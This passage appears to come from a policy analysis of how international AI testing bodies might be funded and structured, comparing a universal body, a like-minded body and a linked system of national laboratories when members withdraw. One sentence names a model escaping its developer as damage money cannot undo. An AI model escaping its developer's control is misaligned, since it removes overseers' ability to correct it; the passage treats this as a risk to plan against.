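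The small loss in the linked system is a little misleading. Suppose its members spend another $54 million on their own laboratories, in the same shares. A's departure then removes $11.9 million of testing as well as $1.3 million from the office, for the same total of $13.2 million. But A's testers keep their jobs, working for A alone, and no other laboratory has to dismiss anyone. The other members could replace the office's missing $1.3 million by paying about 28% more towards it, if the levy rose by the same percentage. Each of the ten smaller states would pay less than $70,000 a year extra.

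But the linked system puts small members at a disadvantage from the start. Each of the ten would have only about $2.2 million a year for its own laboratory, which is too little to test the most advanced models properly. A universal body could pool their money in one good laboratory. In a linked system, several small states would have to share one, perhaps by region, or use a richer country's laboratory, as Burnham has offered.

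### What money cannot repair

A full reserve would not restore access to A's closed models. The universal body could keep its staff for 27 months and still be unable to test those models before release. The like-minded body and the remaining laboratories in a linked system would be in the same position.

Money also cannot make the other camp believe a finding. If B left the universal body, the body could replace B's testers within a year or so, but its reports on B's models would lose much of their authority in B. The like-minded body would have this problem from the start. The linked system would keep some common ground, because outsiders could still judge the later work of B's laboratory against its published comparison results until the methods changed.

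Paying experts to write new test questions can partly repair a leak, but no amount of money can bring back a model that has escaped its developer or a weapon design that a criminal has already copied from a model. The channel for urgent warnings should therefore not depend on the rest of the structure. The common office could run it for a small part of its $6 million and keep it open to former members.

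A country that left would also find it easier to return to a linked system. To rejoin the universal body, A might have to settle its arrears and win a vote in which B could organise the opposition. In a linked system, A's laboratory could take part in the next comparison, and the others could accept its results again once it had passed.
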